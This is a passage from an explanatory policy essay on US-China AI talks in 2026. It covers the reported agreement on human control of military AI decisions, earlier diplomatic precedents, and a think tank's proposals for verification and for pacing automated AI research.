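Bessent gave the most specific account, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that competition between the two countries would not affect this. Voice of America (2026) pointed out in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Even if both sides mean it, neither could easily check whether a person made the other's decisions or just approved what a machine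 suggested.

#### Which side do these events support?

The 2026 talks are evidence that the United States and China can cooperate despite export controls, and so are two earlier events. The two governments held their first official talks on AI in May 2024, and Chinese officials took part even though they complained about American restrictions. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, about two weeks before the United States greatly expanded its chip controls.

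However, Beijing sometimes stops safety talks over other disputes. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. It could also suspend the AI dialogue if Washington tightened export controls again, and that dialogue might be the easiest to give up because it is non-binding.

The summit also gives little support to the argument that a lead makes restraint easier. Trump, whose country was ahead, opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A lead may make restraint less risky, but a government still has to want it. Xi's position was also easier to take, because the country that is behind has less to lose from rules that slow everyone down.

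The Washington think tank IFP recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying compliance. It cites a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to prepare to work with other countries to control the pace of automated AI research. Technical experts could begin this work while the two governments still disagree about chips. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
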